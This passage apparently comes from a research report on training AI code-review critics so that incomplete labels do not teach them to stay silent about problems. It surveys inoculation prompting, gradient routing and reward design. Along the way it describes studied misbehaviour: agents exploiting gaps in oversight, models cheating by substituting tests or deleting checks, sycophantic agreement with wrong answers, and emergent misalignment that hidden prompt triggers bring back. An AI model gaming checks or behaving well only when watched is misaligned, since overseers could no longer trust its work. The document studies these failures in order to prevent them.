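3. The model trains on these examples in the usual way.
4. Users get the model without the added request.

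Tan and colleagues first tried this on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 normally learned both traits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without the capitals. The method also worked when only some examples had the unwanted trait. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

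They then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This substantially reduced the misalignment in each case, and the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

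The other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), measured in *Inoculation Prompting* whether models still learned the skill that the data was supposed to teach. In one of their four settings, they trained a small model on code that passed a visible test but failed on most other inputs. The training prompts requested such code. The resulting model cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than a model trained without the request. With two of the four wordings of the request, it also wrote more correct solutions than before training, although every training example was a cheat.

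Their sentiment experiment is the closest to training a reward model. Llama 3 8B learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all others scored 0 to 2. A model could therefore do well in training by looking only for ambiance, and the trained model did badly on test reviews that reversed the pattern. Adding a sentence about the pattern to the training prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy. Sentences about the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

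In a third experiment, which resembles training a critic, Gemma 2B checked users' answers to greatest common divisor problems. The users in the training data were always right, so the model learned to agree and then confirmed wrong answers too. Most training prompts that told it to treat the user's answer as correct made it confirm fewer wrong answers after training. The wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

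Developers already use the method on large models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning.

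### Why an expected label teaches less

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added request makes the training answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In the earlier end-marker example, a scoping instruction that raised the marker's probability from 0.3 to 0.95 would cut the push towards stopping from 0.7 to 0.05.

Their experiments support this explanation. A prompt about writing code that often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors did not. After they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals, a prompt that relied on this association could inoculate against capitals, which it couldn't do before. A prompt apparently works only if the model already connects it with the behaviour.

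Wichers and colleagues turned the idea into a simple model. Applied to silence about the loop error, it is

S_after = S_before + k × (target − S_instructed)

S_before and S_after are the shares of reviews that omit the error under the default prompt, before and after training. S_instructed is the share that omit it under the scoping instruction before training, and the target is the share of labels that omit it. The transfer factor k is the fraction of the change under the training prompt that carries over to the default prompt.

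Suppose the critic omits the loop error in 20% of its reviews by default and in 95% under the scoping instruction. The error never appears in the labels, so the target is 1.0. If half of any change carries over from the training prompt to the prompt users write, k is 0.5.

| Training prompt | Silence before training | Push towards 1.0 | Amount carried over | Silence under the user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
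| No instruction | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Scoping instruction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

Training without the instruction triples the rate of silence, while training with it barely changes the rate. After training without the instruction, the whole change carries over if users write exactly the training prompt, and the rate reaches 1.0. The instruction protects mostly by making training change the model less, not by limiting how much of the change carries over. Even if the whole change carried over (k = 1), the rate after training with the instruction would be only 0.25.

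Under this model, training can also make the critic less silent by default. If one label in ten mentioned the loop error, the target silence rate would be 0.90, below the 0.95 that the instruction already produces. Training would then push the critic to mention the error more often, and default silence would fall slightly, to 0.175. Wichers and colleagues saw one such reversal in a small experiment with other traits.

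Developers can also choose an instruction with little compute by testing several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four tests, the correlation between the amount of unwanted behaviour an instruction produced before training and its success after training ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed with a base model that had never learned to follow instructions.

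Some capable models could also cause this difficulty if they rarely stay silent about problems even when instructed to. If a critic omitted loop errors as rarely as Claude Opus 4.8 omitted dangerous findings under the strictest prompt in Shin's radiology tests, silence under the instruction would be 0.04 and the push would be 0.96. The instruction would then offer almost no protection. However, the critic might omit loop errors more often, because they are less alarming than a collapsed lung.

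These calculations assume that training continues until the model matches the labels and that k is about the same for every behaviour. In the small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across 32 combinations of traits and prompts. Longer training may weaken the protection. Preliminary results in two of the four main settings suggested that longer training can override the model's original understanding of the prompt.

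### Losing the skill along with the silence

The equation also applies to the skill the developer wants. Suppose the critic finds 60% of injections before training, and the labels would raise this to 90%. If the instruction doesn't affect how many it finds and k is 0.5, only half of the 30-point gain carries over, and the critic finds 75% by default.

A scoping instruction could make this worse, because it names the problem the critic is supposed to learn about. If the untrained critic already finds 80% of injections with the instruction alone, training can add only 10 points. Five of those points carry over, and the critic finds 65% by default.

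Wichers and colleagues observed this kind of loss. They first trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses, with a request for brevity in the prompt. The trained model kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When they instead used empathetic, playful responses and requested playfulness, the model failed to learn empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the request had already produced much of the empathy that the training was meant to teach.

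The brevity result is encouraging for critics, since a critic that leaves out problems also ends its reviews early. But an instruction should specify the right kind of brevity. In the divisor experiment, requests for praise made the trained model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. Similarly, an instruction to keep reviews short might stop the critic from learning to be terse but not from learning to pass over loops.

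*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) raises a more general objection. A model can tie whatever it learns to any fixed sentence in its training prompts, even an irrelevant one. If the developer then removes the sentence, everything the model learned weakens, including the wanted skill. A drop in unwanted behaviour might therefore come mostly from the change of prompt rather than from the meaning of the request.

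To test this, they repeated seven experiments from the two original papers and added irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", to the training prompts. In five of the seven, these sentences suppressed some of the traits the model would otherwise have learned. They had the opposite effect in the Spanish and capitals experiment, and one experiment was inconclusive. Inoculation prompts strongly reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted one in five experiments. In three of those, however, the "wanted" trait was a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, so the two traits were hard to separate.

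When thousands of paraphrases replaced the one fixed request, models had no single sentence to tie their behaviour to. They regained much of the wanted trait, but the unwanted trait usually came back too. Riché and Warncke used fairly weak models and trained only one for each data point. They conclude that inoculation, when it works well, is mainly a real effect, but that some published results probably overstate it.

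They also warn against requests that describe the training answer completely, because training has little effect of any kind on a model that can already satisfy the request. "Report the SQL injection, explain how to fix it, and mention nothing else" is close to such a request. A capable critic would match most of the labels before training, so it would keep its habit of reporting loop errors but hardly get better at finding injections.

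### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation may make a behaviour depend on the prompt without removing it. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained small Qwen models on five sets of harmful advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence in every training prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training sentence restored. That sentence is an explicit instruction to be malicious, so some of the increase may come from the models following it.

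Harmless prompts can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers. Most of the models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never identified themselves as Hitler when they had no system prompt. But the behaviour returned at substantial rates when the system prompt was "When roleplaying, be funny!" or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and far fewer prompts triggered the behaviour when the inoculation prompt was worded differently.

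For a critic, some of this would be harmless. A user who types the scoping instruction wants a review of injections only, so a critic that leaves out the loop error is following the request. A request such as "Report every problem, not only SQL injections" is worrying because it means the opposite of the scoping instruction but shares many of its words. If critics behave like the inoculated persona models, they could give narrow reviews to the users who most explicitly ask for everything.

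Reading the prompts may not reveal which ones bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state under each test prompt with its average state under the training prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the ranking of prompts by internal similarity correlated with their ranking by misalignment at 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the ranking by text similarity. In a version of the experiment with capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. A developer with access to the model's internals could use this measure to choose which open prompts to test, although the result is only a correlation.

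The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. When another model had written the answers, restoring that prompt led to misalignment in about 22% of responses. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was about 12%, and prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning caused no misalignment. Human reviewers or stronger models usually write the labels for a critic, so training a critic is closer to the first case, where misalignment was more common.

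Several groups have tried to remove the triggers. Africa and Holmes replaced the English request with an invented token that users can't type. For Qwen models trained on reckless sports advice, this cut misalignment under the English request from 32% to 0.1%. But the token failed against sycophancy and harassment. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a similar token was easier to get around, and an ordinary word such as "sandbox" in the prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.38. Gautam and Shah (2026), in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, report that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike to different prompts, weakens the triggers and takes few resources. For the shop critic, that could mean training it to give the same full review under many open prompts.

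### Adding a few complete reviews

If every training example includes the scoping instruction, the critic never sees an example of the review it should write when the instruction is absent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) fills this gap with stratified inoculation. The method needs a small number of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. It puts these under varied ordinary prompts and gives all other examples the inoculation prompt.

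In their experiments, 5% of the examples were clean, and the developers repeated them to make up 25% of training. A developer with 4,000 code reviews could do the same by having experts complete 200 of them. The critic would train on each complete review five times, with prompts such as "Review this code" and "Report every problem", and on 3,000 scoped reviews with the scoping instruction.

Across six pairs of traits, stratified inoculation reduced the unwanted trait more than plain inoculation did and preserved more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain. Some of the ordinary prompts explicitly contradicted the inoculation prompt, which should help with requests like "not only SQL injections".

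In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, misplacing flawed examples under ordinary prompts substantially increased the unwanted trait, but misplacing clean examples under the inoculation prompt hardly changed it. A developer should therefore use the scoping instruction whenever it is unclear whether a review is complete. Otherwise, a supposedly complete review that misses a loop error would teach the critic to stay silent under the prompts where it should report everything.

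The complete reviews should also include injections. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this in only one setup, where clean examples without the wanted trait kept the unwanted trait low but did little to preserve the wanted trait.

Africa and Holmes tested stratified inoculation on newer models with the divisor problems, in which a user proposes an answer and the model may or may not point out that it is wrong. Qwen3.6-27B endorsed 29.8% of wrong answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.7% after stratified inoculation. OLMo-3.1-32B endorsed about 15% in both cases. Endorsing a wrong answer is fairly close to a critic's silence, since both fail to report an error. The results suggest that the benefit could depend on the model.

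Inoculation adapters don't use prompts. An adapter is a small set of weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. Riché and colleagues first train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns from the mixed data, after which they discard the first. For the shop critic, the first adapter could learn from reviews that omit obvious faults in unrelated work. It would already make the model omit faults during the main training, so that training would push the second adapter less toward doing the same.

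Adapters could help with a critic that won't leave out serious problems even when asked to. In three setups where a request couldn't produce the unwanted trait, adapters suppressed it well, while inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods. Adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers. Across all nine setups, they had the best observed balance between keeping the wanted trait and removing the unwanted one, but the results were too uncertain to show how much better they were than other methods. The simplest adapter method tended to lose more of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. When Africa and Holmes tried an adapter on sports advice, it erased the wanted trait.

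### An instruction for the shop critic

None of these experiments trained a model to list the problems in a piece of work. There is strong evidence, across many models and kinds of behaviour, that a request in the training prompt can weaken an unwanted trait. The results on sentiment scores and divisor problems make it plausible that this extends to reward models and critics. But most of the traits studied are things a model adds to its answers, such as Spanish or bad advice, while silence about a problem is an omission. It is therefore an inference that a scoping instruction would preserve reports of loop errors.

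For fine-tuning on the injection-only labels, the developer could add this to each scoped example:

> The reference reviews for this code record only SQL injections. They leave out every other problem, however serious, and your review should do the same.

The first sentence describes the labels. In the sentiment experiment, stating the pattern in the data worked better than telling the model what score to give. The second sentence asks for the omission directly, because it has to make the untrained critic stay silent. Neither sentence tells the critic how to find an injection or explain a fix, so the critic should still have something to learn. Wichers and colleagues found in preliminary tests that putting the request in the user's message preserved skills better than putting it in the system prompt.

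The developer can add the instruction to every scoped example without checking which ones contain other faults. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts on data without the unwanted behaviour, the models didn't perform significantly worse on the main tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions in general.

Labels with a different scope need a different instruction. For mathematical solutions, the developer could state that the labels mark only the first wrong step, and for translations, that annotators marked at most five errors. General code review data is harder to describe because nobody knows what the reviewers overlooked. The developer could state only that the reviews may be incomplete, and in the sentiment experiment, vague requests worked less well than specific ones.

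Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a critic that obeys the scoping instruction will rarely mention the loop error during training. Even a reward that credited verified extra findings would then have little to reinforce. Riché and colleagues list a similar drawback of inoculation prompts, which can lead a model to try more of the unwanted strategies while it learns. The instruction therefore suits rewards that would penalise the extra finding anyway.

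Before training, the developer should try several wordings of the scoping instruction on functions that contain both a loop error and an injection. The best wording would make the critic leave out most loop errors while changing the share of injections it finds as little as possible. The developer could then train three copies of the critic on the same labels, one with no added sentence, one with the scoping instruction and one with an irrelevant sentence about Venus. If the copy with the scoping instruction reported more loop errors than the other two under a range of open prompts, and found injections about as well as the copy with no added sentence, the instruction's meaning would be the likely reason. If the sentence about Venus worked just as well, the benefit would come from changing the prompt after training, and the developer would have to check whether the critic had also become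 worse at finding injections.

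## Changing the labels, the reward and the review process

Developers can use a scoping instruction to explain incomplete labels to the model without changing them. They can also prevent the labels from training the model to stay silent, reward it for finding problems that the labels missed, or organise reviews so that they depend less on one critic.

### Leaving unmarked items out of the loss

Developers can choose the weight λ of an unmarked item in the training loss. The item counts as a full negative when λ is 1 and has no effect when λ is 0.

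*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) tested this on a model that finds names, addresses and other personal information in text. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, had labelled 1,652 of the training examples and missed some of the personal information. Graehl trained the tagger twice. The first run counted the unmarked words in these examples as negatives, and the second left those words out of the loss. Examples with complete labels kept their negatives.

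Leaving the words out raised recall by 2.8 percentage points and lowered precision by 0.26 points. F1, which combines the two, rose by 1.5 points. The incompletely labelled examples made up only 10% of what the tagger was trained on, so a large effect was unlikely. Weights of 0.05 and 0.20 both gave worse results than a weight of zero. The comparison is between two training runs and a single baseline run, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

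Gemma's omissions weren't confined to one kind of information. For collections that human annotators had labelled for only some kinds, Graehl counted unmarked text as a negative only for the kinds that the collection covered. This rule is better suited to scoped labels. With security-only labels for code, an unmarked injection would count as a negative, but an unmarked loop error would have no effect. Adding these collections improved the tagger considerably on human-labelled tests, but the study doesn't isolate the rule's contribution. The rule also assumes that labels are complete within the scope, and Graehl found missing labels there too.

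For a critic, the developer would have to lower the weight of the end marker instead. Suppose that for code with both of the shop's faults, the training data has nine reviews that stop after the injection for every complete review that goes on to the loop. If the critic fits this data perfectly and can't tell the two kinds of review apart, it stops after the injection with probability

9λ / (9λ + 1)

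where λ is the weight of the end marker in the nine scoped reviews.

| Weight of the end marker | Reviews that stop after the injection | Reviews that mention the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Without the complete reviews, any weight above zero would eventually teach the critic to stop every time, because nothing in the data would teach it to continue. At a weight of zero, the critic would get no practice at stopping and might ramble or invent faults. Some of the complete reviews should therefore cover code with one fault or none. The main cost of this remedy is paying experts to write the complete reviews.

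### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight in a network. Training computes a set of adjustments from each example, called the gradient. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments for chosen examples, so that those examples change only one part of the network, which the developer can later switch off.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this in a gridworld, a simulated five-by-five grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. One square held a diamond and another held a ghost, and reaching either ended the episode. The developer wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but could check which one it had reached only in some episodes. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only there.

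The agent's network had a diamond module, a ghost module and a gate that mixed their outputs. Training depended on how the episode ended:

| End of the episode | What training changed |
|---|---|
| Diamond, under oversight | The diamond module, with the gate trained to select it |
| Ghost, under oversight | The ghost module, with the gate trained to select it |
| Either, without oversight | The whole network, as in ordinary training |

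After training, Cloud and colleagues used only the diamond module, which outperformed the other methods even when just 1% of squares were under oversight. At 5%, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much oversight.

One of those methods penalised the agent for reaching a ghost under oversight and rewarded every other ending. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ones where there was no oversight. Another method discarded every episode that had no oversight, and its agent failed to learn the task. The first agent trained for a fixed number of steps, and a developer might have got a better result by stopping before it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight.

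Cloud and colleagues think routing works beyond the labelled episodes because of an effect they call absorption. Once the ghost module has learned to seek ghosts, it also contributes in unlabelled episodes, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn the same thing. They acknowledge that the gridworld is simplistic and that the method needs careful tuning. The method also requires the network to keep working sensibly after part of it is removed.

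*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models. Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and it also returned the test that checked its answer. It could cheat by substituting a test that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number once. A monitor could detect only the substituted tests.

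When Ward and colleagues penalised the detected cheating, the model stopped substituting tests but deleted the check in about 26% of its answers. When they used routing instead, they left the reward unchanged and let detected cheating update only a removable set of extra weights. After they removed those weights, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and when the model had no way to cheat, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common, probably because substituting the test still earned full reward. The experiment shows that routing can avoid pushing a model towards undetected faults, but not that it can remove such faults once they are established.

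Neither study trained a critic. If the developer routed whole scoped reviews to a removable part of the network, removing that part would probably also remove much of what the critic had learned about injections. The developer could instead route only the end markers there and let the words about the injection update the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues routed individual tokens in their language-model experiments, so this is feasible, but how it would affect a critic's silence is unknown.

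### Findings missing from the reference list

Adding criteria during training, as Rezaei and colleagues did with rubrics, lengthens a reference list but can't guarantee that it is complete. A reward that treats every unlisted finding as false will therefore penalize some correct ones.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, chose not to report precision for this reason. They ran review agents on 339 pieces of code written by coding agents and reported only how many of 882 known problems the review agents found. A language model had compiled the list of problems by comparing each piece of code with a reference solution, so the list included only problems that this comparison revealed. A comment that matched nothing on the list could still be right, and its validity sometimes depended on how one interpreted the design.

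They had tested the same way of compiling lists on 100 changes that people had reviewed. Given both the original and the corrected code, the language model identified about 81% of the concerns the reviewers had raised.

Their results also show how much a reference list can depend on who writes it. On one set of code, one agent saw only the code, while another also used a record of how the code was written. Both agents found the same 71 listed problems. Only the agent with the record found another 58, and only the code-only agent found another 28. If the code-only agent's reviews had been the reference list, 58 of the other agent's 129 matches (45%) would have counted as false.

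A fairer reward would give 1 for a confirmed finding, −1 for a refuted one and 0 for one that remains unresolved. Suppose a reported loop error is real with probability 0.9, but the available checks can settle only 30% of such claims. The expected reward for mentioning the error is then 0.27 − 0.03 = 0.24. If unresolved claims also received −1, it would be 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, and training would discourage a comment that is very likely to be correct. However, giving 0 for unresolved claims lets a critic add any number of claims that nobody can check, so the developer may need to apply a small penalty to each comment.

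### Checking by execution, by a second model or by people

Running the code can confirm a finding that isn't on any list. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a coding agent had added a feature to cattrs, a library that converts raw data into structured objects. The reviewer suspected that the feature ignored developers' own conversion rules, so it set up a rule that always returned 999 and supplied the value 1. It got back 1 instead of 999, which confirmed that the feature ignored the rule.

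A failed test doesn't always prove a fault, because the test may check for something the code was never meant to do. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, has an agent review each added test and decide whether the task requires the behaviour it checks. A test can also be as narrow as a label. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human review comments into tests, then checks whether a coding agent can pass them with the help of an automated review, so it doesn't evaluate valuable comments that the human reviewers didn't make. Similarly, *Autonomous Code Review* (2026) measures whether acting on a review changes the result of hidden tests, so fixing a real fault that those tests don't cover would leave the result unchanged.

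A second model can judge comments that are hard to test. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had a model sort review comments into those that matched a human comment, those that were plausible but unmatched, and those that were fabricated. A correct out-of-scope finding would belong in the plausible group, where it wouldn't count as an error. Kumar reports an agreement score of 0.75 for the judge and 0.616 in a check with another model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These scores leave considerable room for error, and a critic trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to write plausible claims instead of true ones.

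People can weigh evidence that neither a test nor a model handles well, but they are slow. For *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two people checked 1,987 review comments by reading the code changes, inspecting the projects and searching the web. They rejected only 25 as false, but most of the comments they checked probably came from human reviewers, so the figure doesn't show how often AI critics are right. Trębacz and colleagues found that even experienced engineers, hired to rate AI comments, struggled to judge code they didn't maintain. Trębacz once dismissed a correct comment on familiar code and realised the mistake only after an hour's work, whereas a hurried rater would have penalised the reviewer.

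Developers' reactions are easier to collect but riskier to use as a reward. Luo and colleagues cite a study of 31,073 exchanges in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial review tool. Some of the rejected comments were wrong, but others were redundant or out of scope. Training on these rejections would teach the reviewer to omit out-of-scope problems even when they are real.

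Execution is the best check for findings that a short test can settle. A model can assess the rest, with people checking a sample of its verdicts, including the comments it rejected.

### A separate field for other problems

A review form could have one field for the requested problems and another for anything else the critic noticed. The security team would get its list of injections, and the critic could still report the loop error.

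However, if the second field is empty in every scoped label, the critic learns to leave it empty. The developer should exclude that field from the loss unless someone has checked the code for other problems. The form should also distinguish "checked, none found" from "not checked", because a blank could mean either.

The closest evidence comes from the coffee company's grader, with its free-text notes, and the critic with an "other agent issue" feature. Neither study compared the same critic with and without a separate field, so they don't show how many more problems a critic would report if it had one. Someone would also have to read the field, and they would soon stop if it were full of trivial remarks.

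### An independent reviewer with an open prompt

Another option is to leave the specialist critic unchanged and have a second reviewer look for every significant problem. This has more direct support, since a second critic in Shin's radiology experiment caught all 24 dangerous findings that the first model had omitted.

Luo and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of the benefit for code. On the set described above, the agent that saw only the code found 28% of the 355 listed problems, and the better-informed agent found 36%. Together they found 157, or 44%. Both agents used the same model, so a second pass can help without a second model. Running the same review twice might also have produced some of the gain. Luo and colleagues repeated their reviews but didn't report how many problems the repeated runs found together.

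The combined list would contain both reviewers' false alarms, and each extra review adds expense and time. For this set, the typical review by the agent that saw only the code cost about $0.56 and took just under two minutes. The typical review by the better-informed agent cost about $1.38 and took just over three minutes.

The second reviewer should not have been trained on the same scoped labels. If two reviewers each miss 30% of loop errors for unrelated reasons, only 9% of those errors get past both. If both learned from the same labels to leave out the same errors, nearly 30% might get past both, and their agreement would make the silence look more trustworthy than it is. The second reviewer should also form its view before it sees the first review, or it may spend its effort checking the injection.

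### The case against reporting everything

OpenAI gave up some recall in its code reviewer so that developers would keep using it. Trębacz and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. They want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

C_saved is the damage a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking a comment, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong comment does. Two invented comments show how the formula works, with these quantities measured in minutes of a developer's time.

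| | Likely serious bug | Style remark |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is correct | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Time saved if correct | 60 | 2 |
| Time to check | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 15 | 15 |
| Expected value | 42 − 5 − 4.5 = 32.5 | 1.8 − 5 − 1.5 = −4.7 |

The reviewer should post the uncertain bug and leave out the style remark, even though the remark is more likely to be correct. With these figures, a serious bug is worth mentioning if the probability that it is real exceeds about 27%. The style remark isn't worth mentioning even if it is certain to be correct, because checking it takes more time than it saves.

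This argument supports silence about unimportant problems, but not about every problem outside a label's scope. If the loop error has a probability of 0.9 and would take up as much time as the serious bug, reporting it saves an average of 47.5 minutes, whether or not the developer asked about injections. Reporting a fault saves more if a clean review would lead the team to skip its own checks, because a missed fault would then be more likely to reach customers.

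False alarms do less harm when a model grades code during training, because they don't interrupt a developer, and the grader can use extra information about the task instead of guessing what the programmer intended. If the style remark took 0.1 minutes to check and a false alarm wasted 1 minute, the remark's expected value would be 1.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.6, so it would then be worth making. Trębacz and colleagues therefore advise against using one model both to review code for developers and to grade it during training. They warn that a code-writing model trained too hard to please an over-sensitive grader could become overly cautious or produce stylised code that frustrates users.

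### Can instructions make a precise reviewer exhaustive again?

A reviewer trained for precision could still be useful for exhaustive checks if an instruction made it report the findings it normally leaves out. Developers could then use the precise setting for everyday changes and the exhaustive one before a major release.

OpenAI's results suggest that instructions can at least move a reviewer in that direction. Trębacz and colleagues varied the guidelines from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible, and their chart shows that this changed the balance between precision and recall. Trębacz says that GPT-5 found more of the real problems when told to list everything, but also raised many more false alarms. GPT-5.1-Codex, a later model with dedicated training for code review, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

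That makes it unlikely that training for precision permanently silenced the reviewer in general. However, GPT-5.1-Codex also ran in special software and had access to the whole project, and Trębacz and colleagues had found that both together improved GPT-5's reviews even without further training. The chart therefore can't show how much recall the training itself added or removed. The average could also hide a loss on one kind of problem.

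OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes a reviewer whose training also differed from training on injection-only labels. The reviewer was trained to find critical flaws, and engineers rated its comments for correctness and importance. Such training would teach a model to leave out doubtful or minor remarks on any subject, but not necessarily a serious loop error. OpenAI also lets users request a review for something specific, such as outdated dependencies, so it evidently expects instructions to change what the reviewer looks for.

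Another of OpenAI's tests varied how long the reviewer had to think and counted how many known problems it found. Trębacz and colleagues point out that the test included only problems people had already identified, so it couldn't show whether new findings were correct. Testing an instruction to report every problem has the same difficulty, because many of the extra comments it produces won't be on the list of known problems.

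A developer could test whether asking for every problem makes a model trained for precision report what it normally leaves out. The developer would train one copy of a model for precision and another on complete reviews, then give both the same tools and ask them to report every problem in the same code. The code should contain minor faults as well as serious ones outside the usual scope, and people should check any findings that aren't on the list of known faults. If the copy trained for precision reported as many real problems of each kind as the other copy, the request would have worked.
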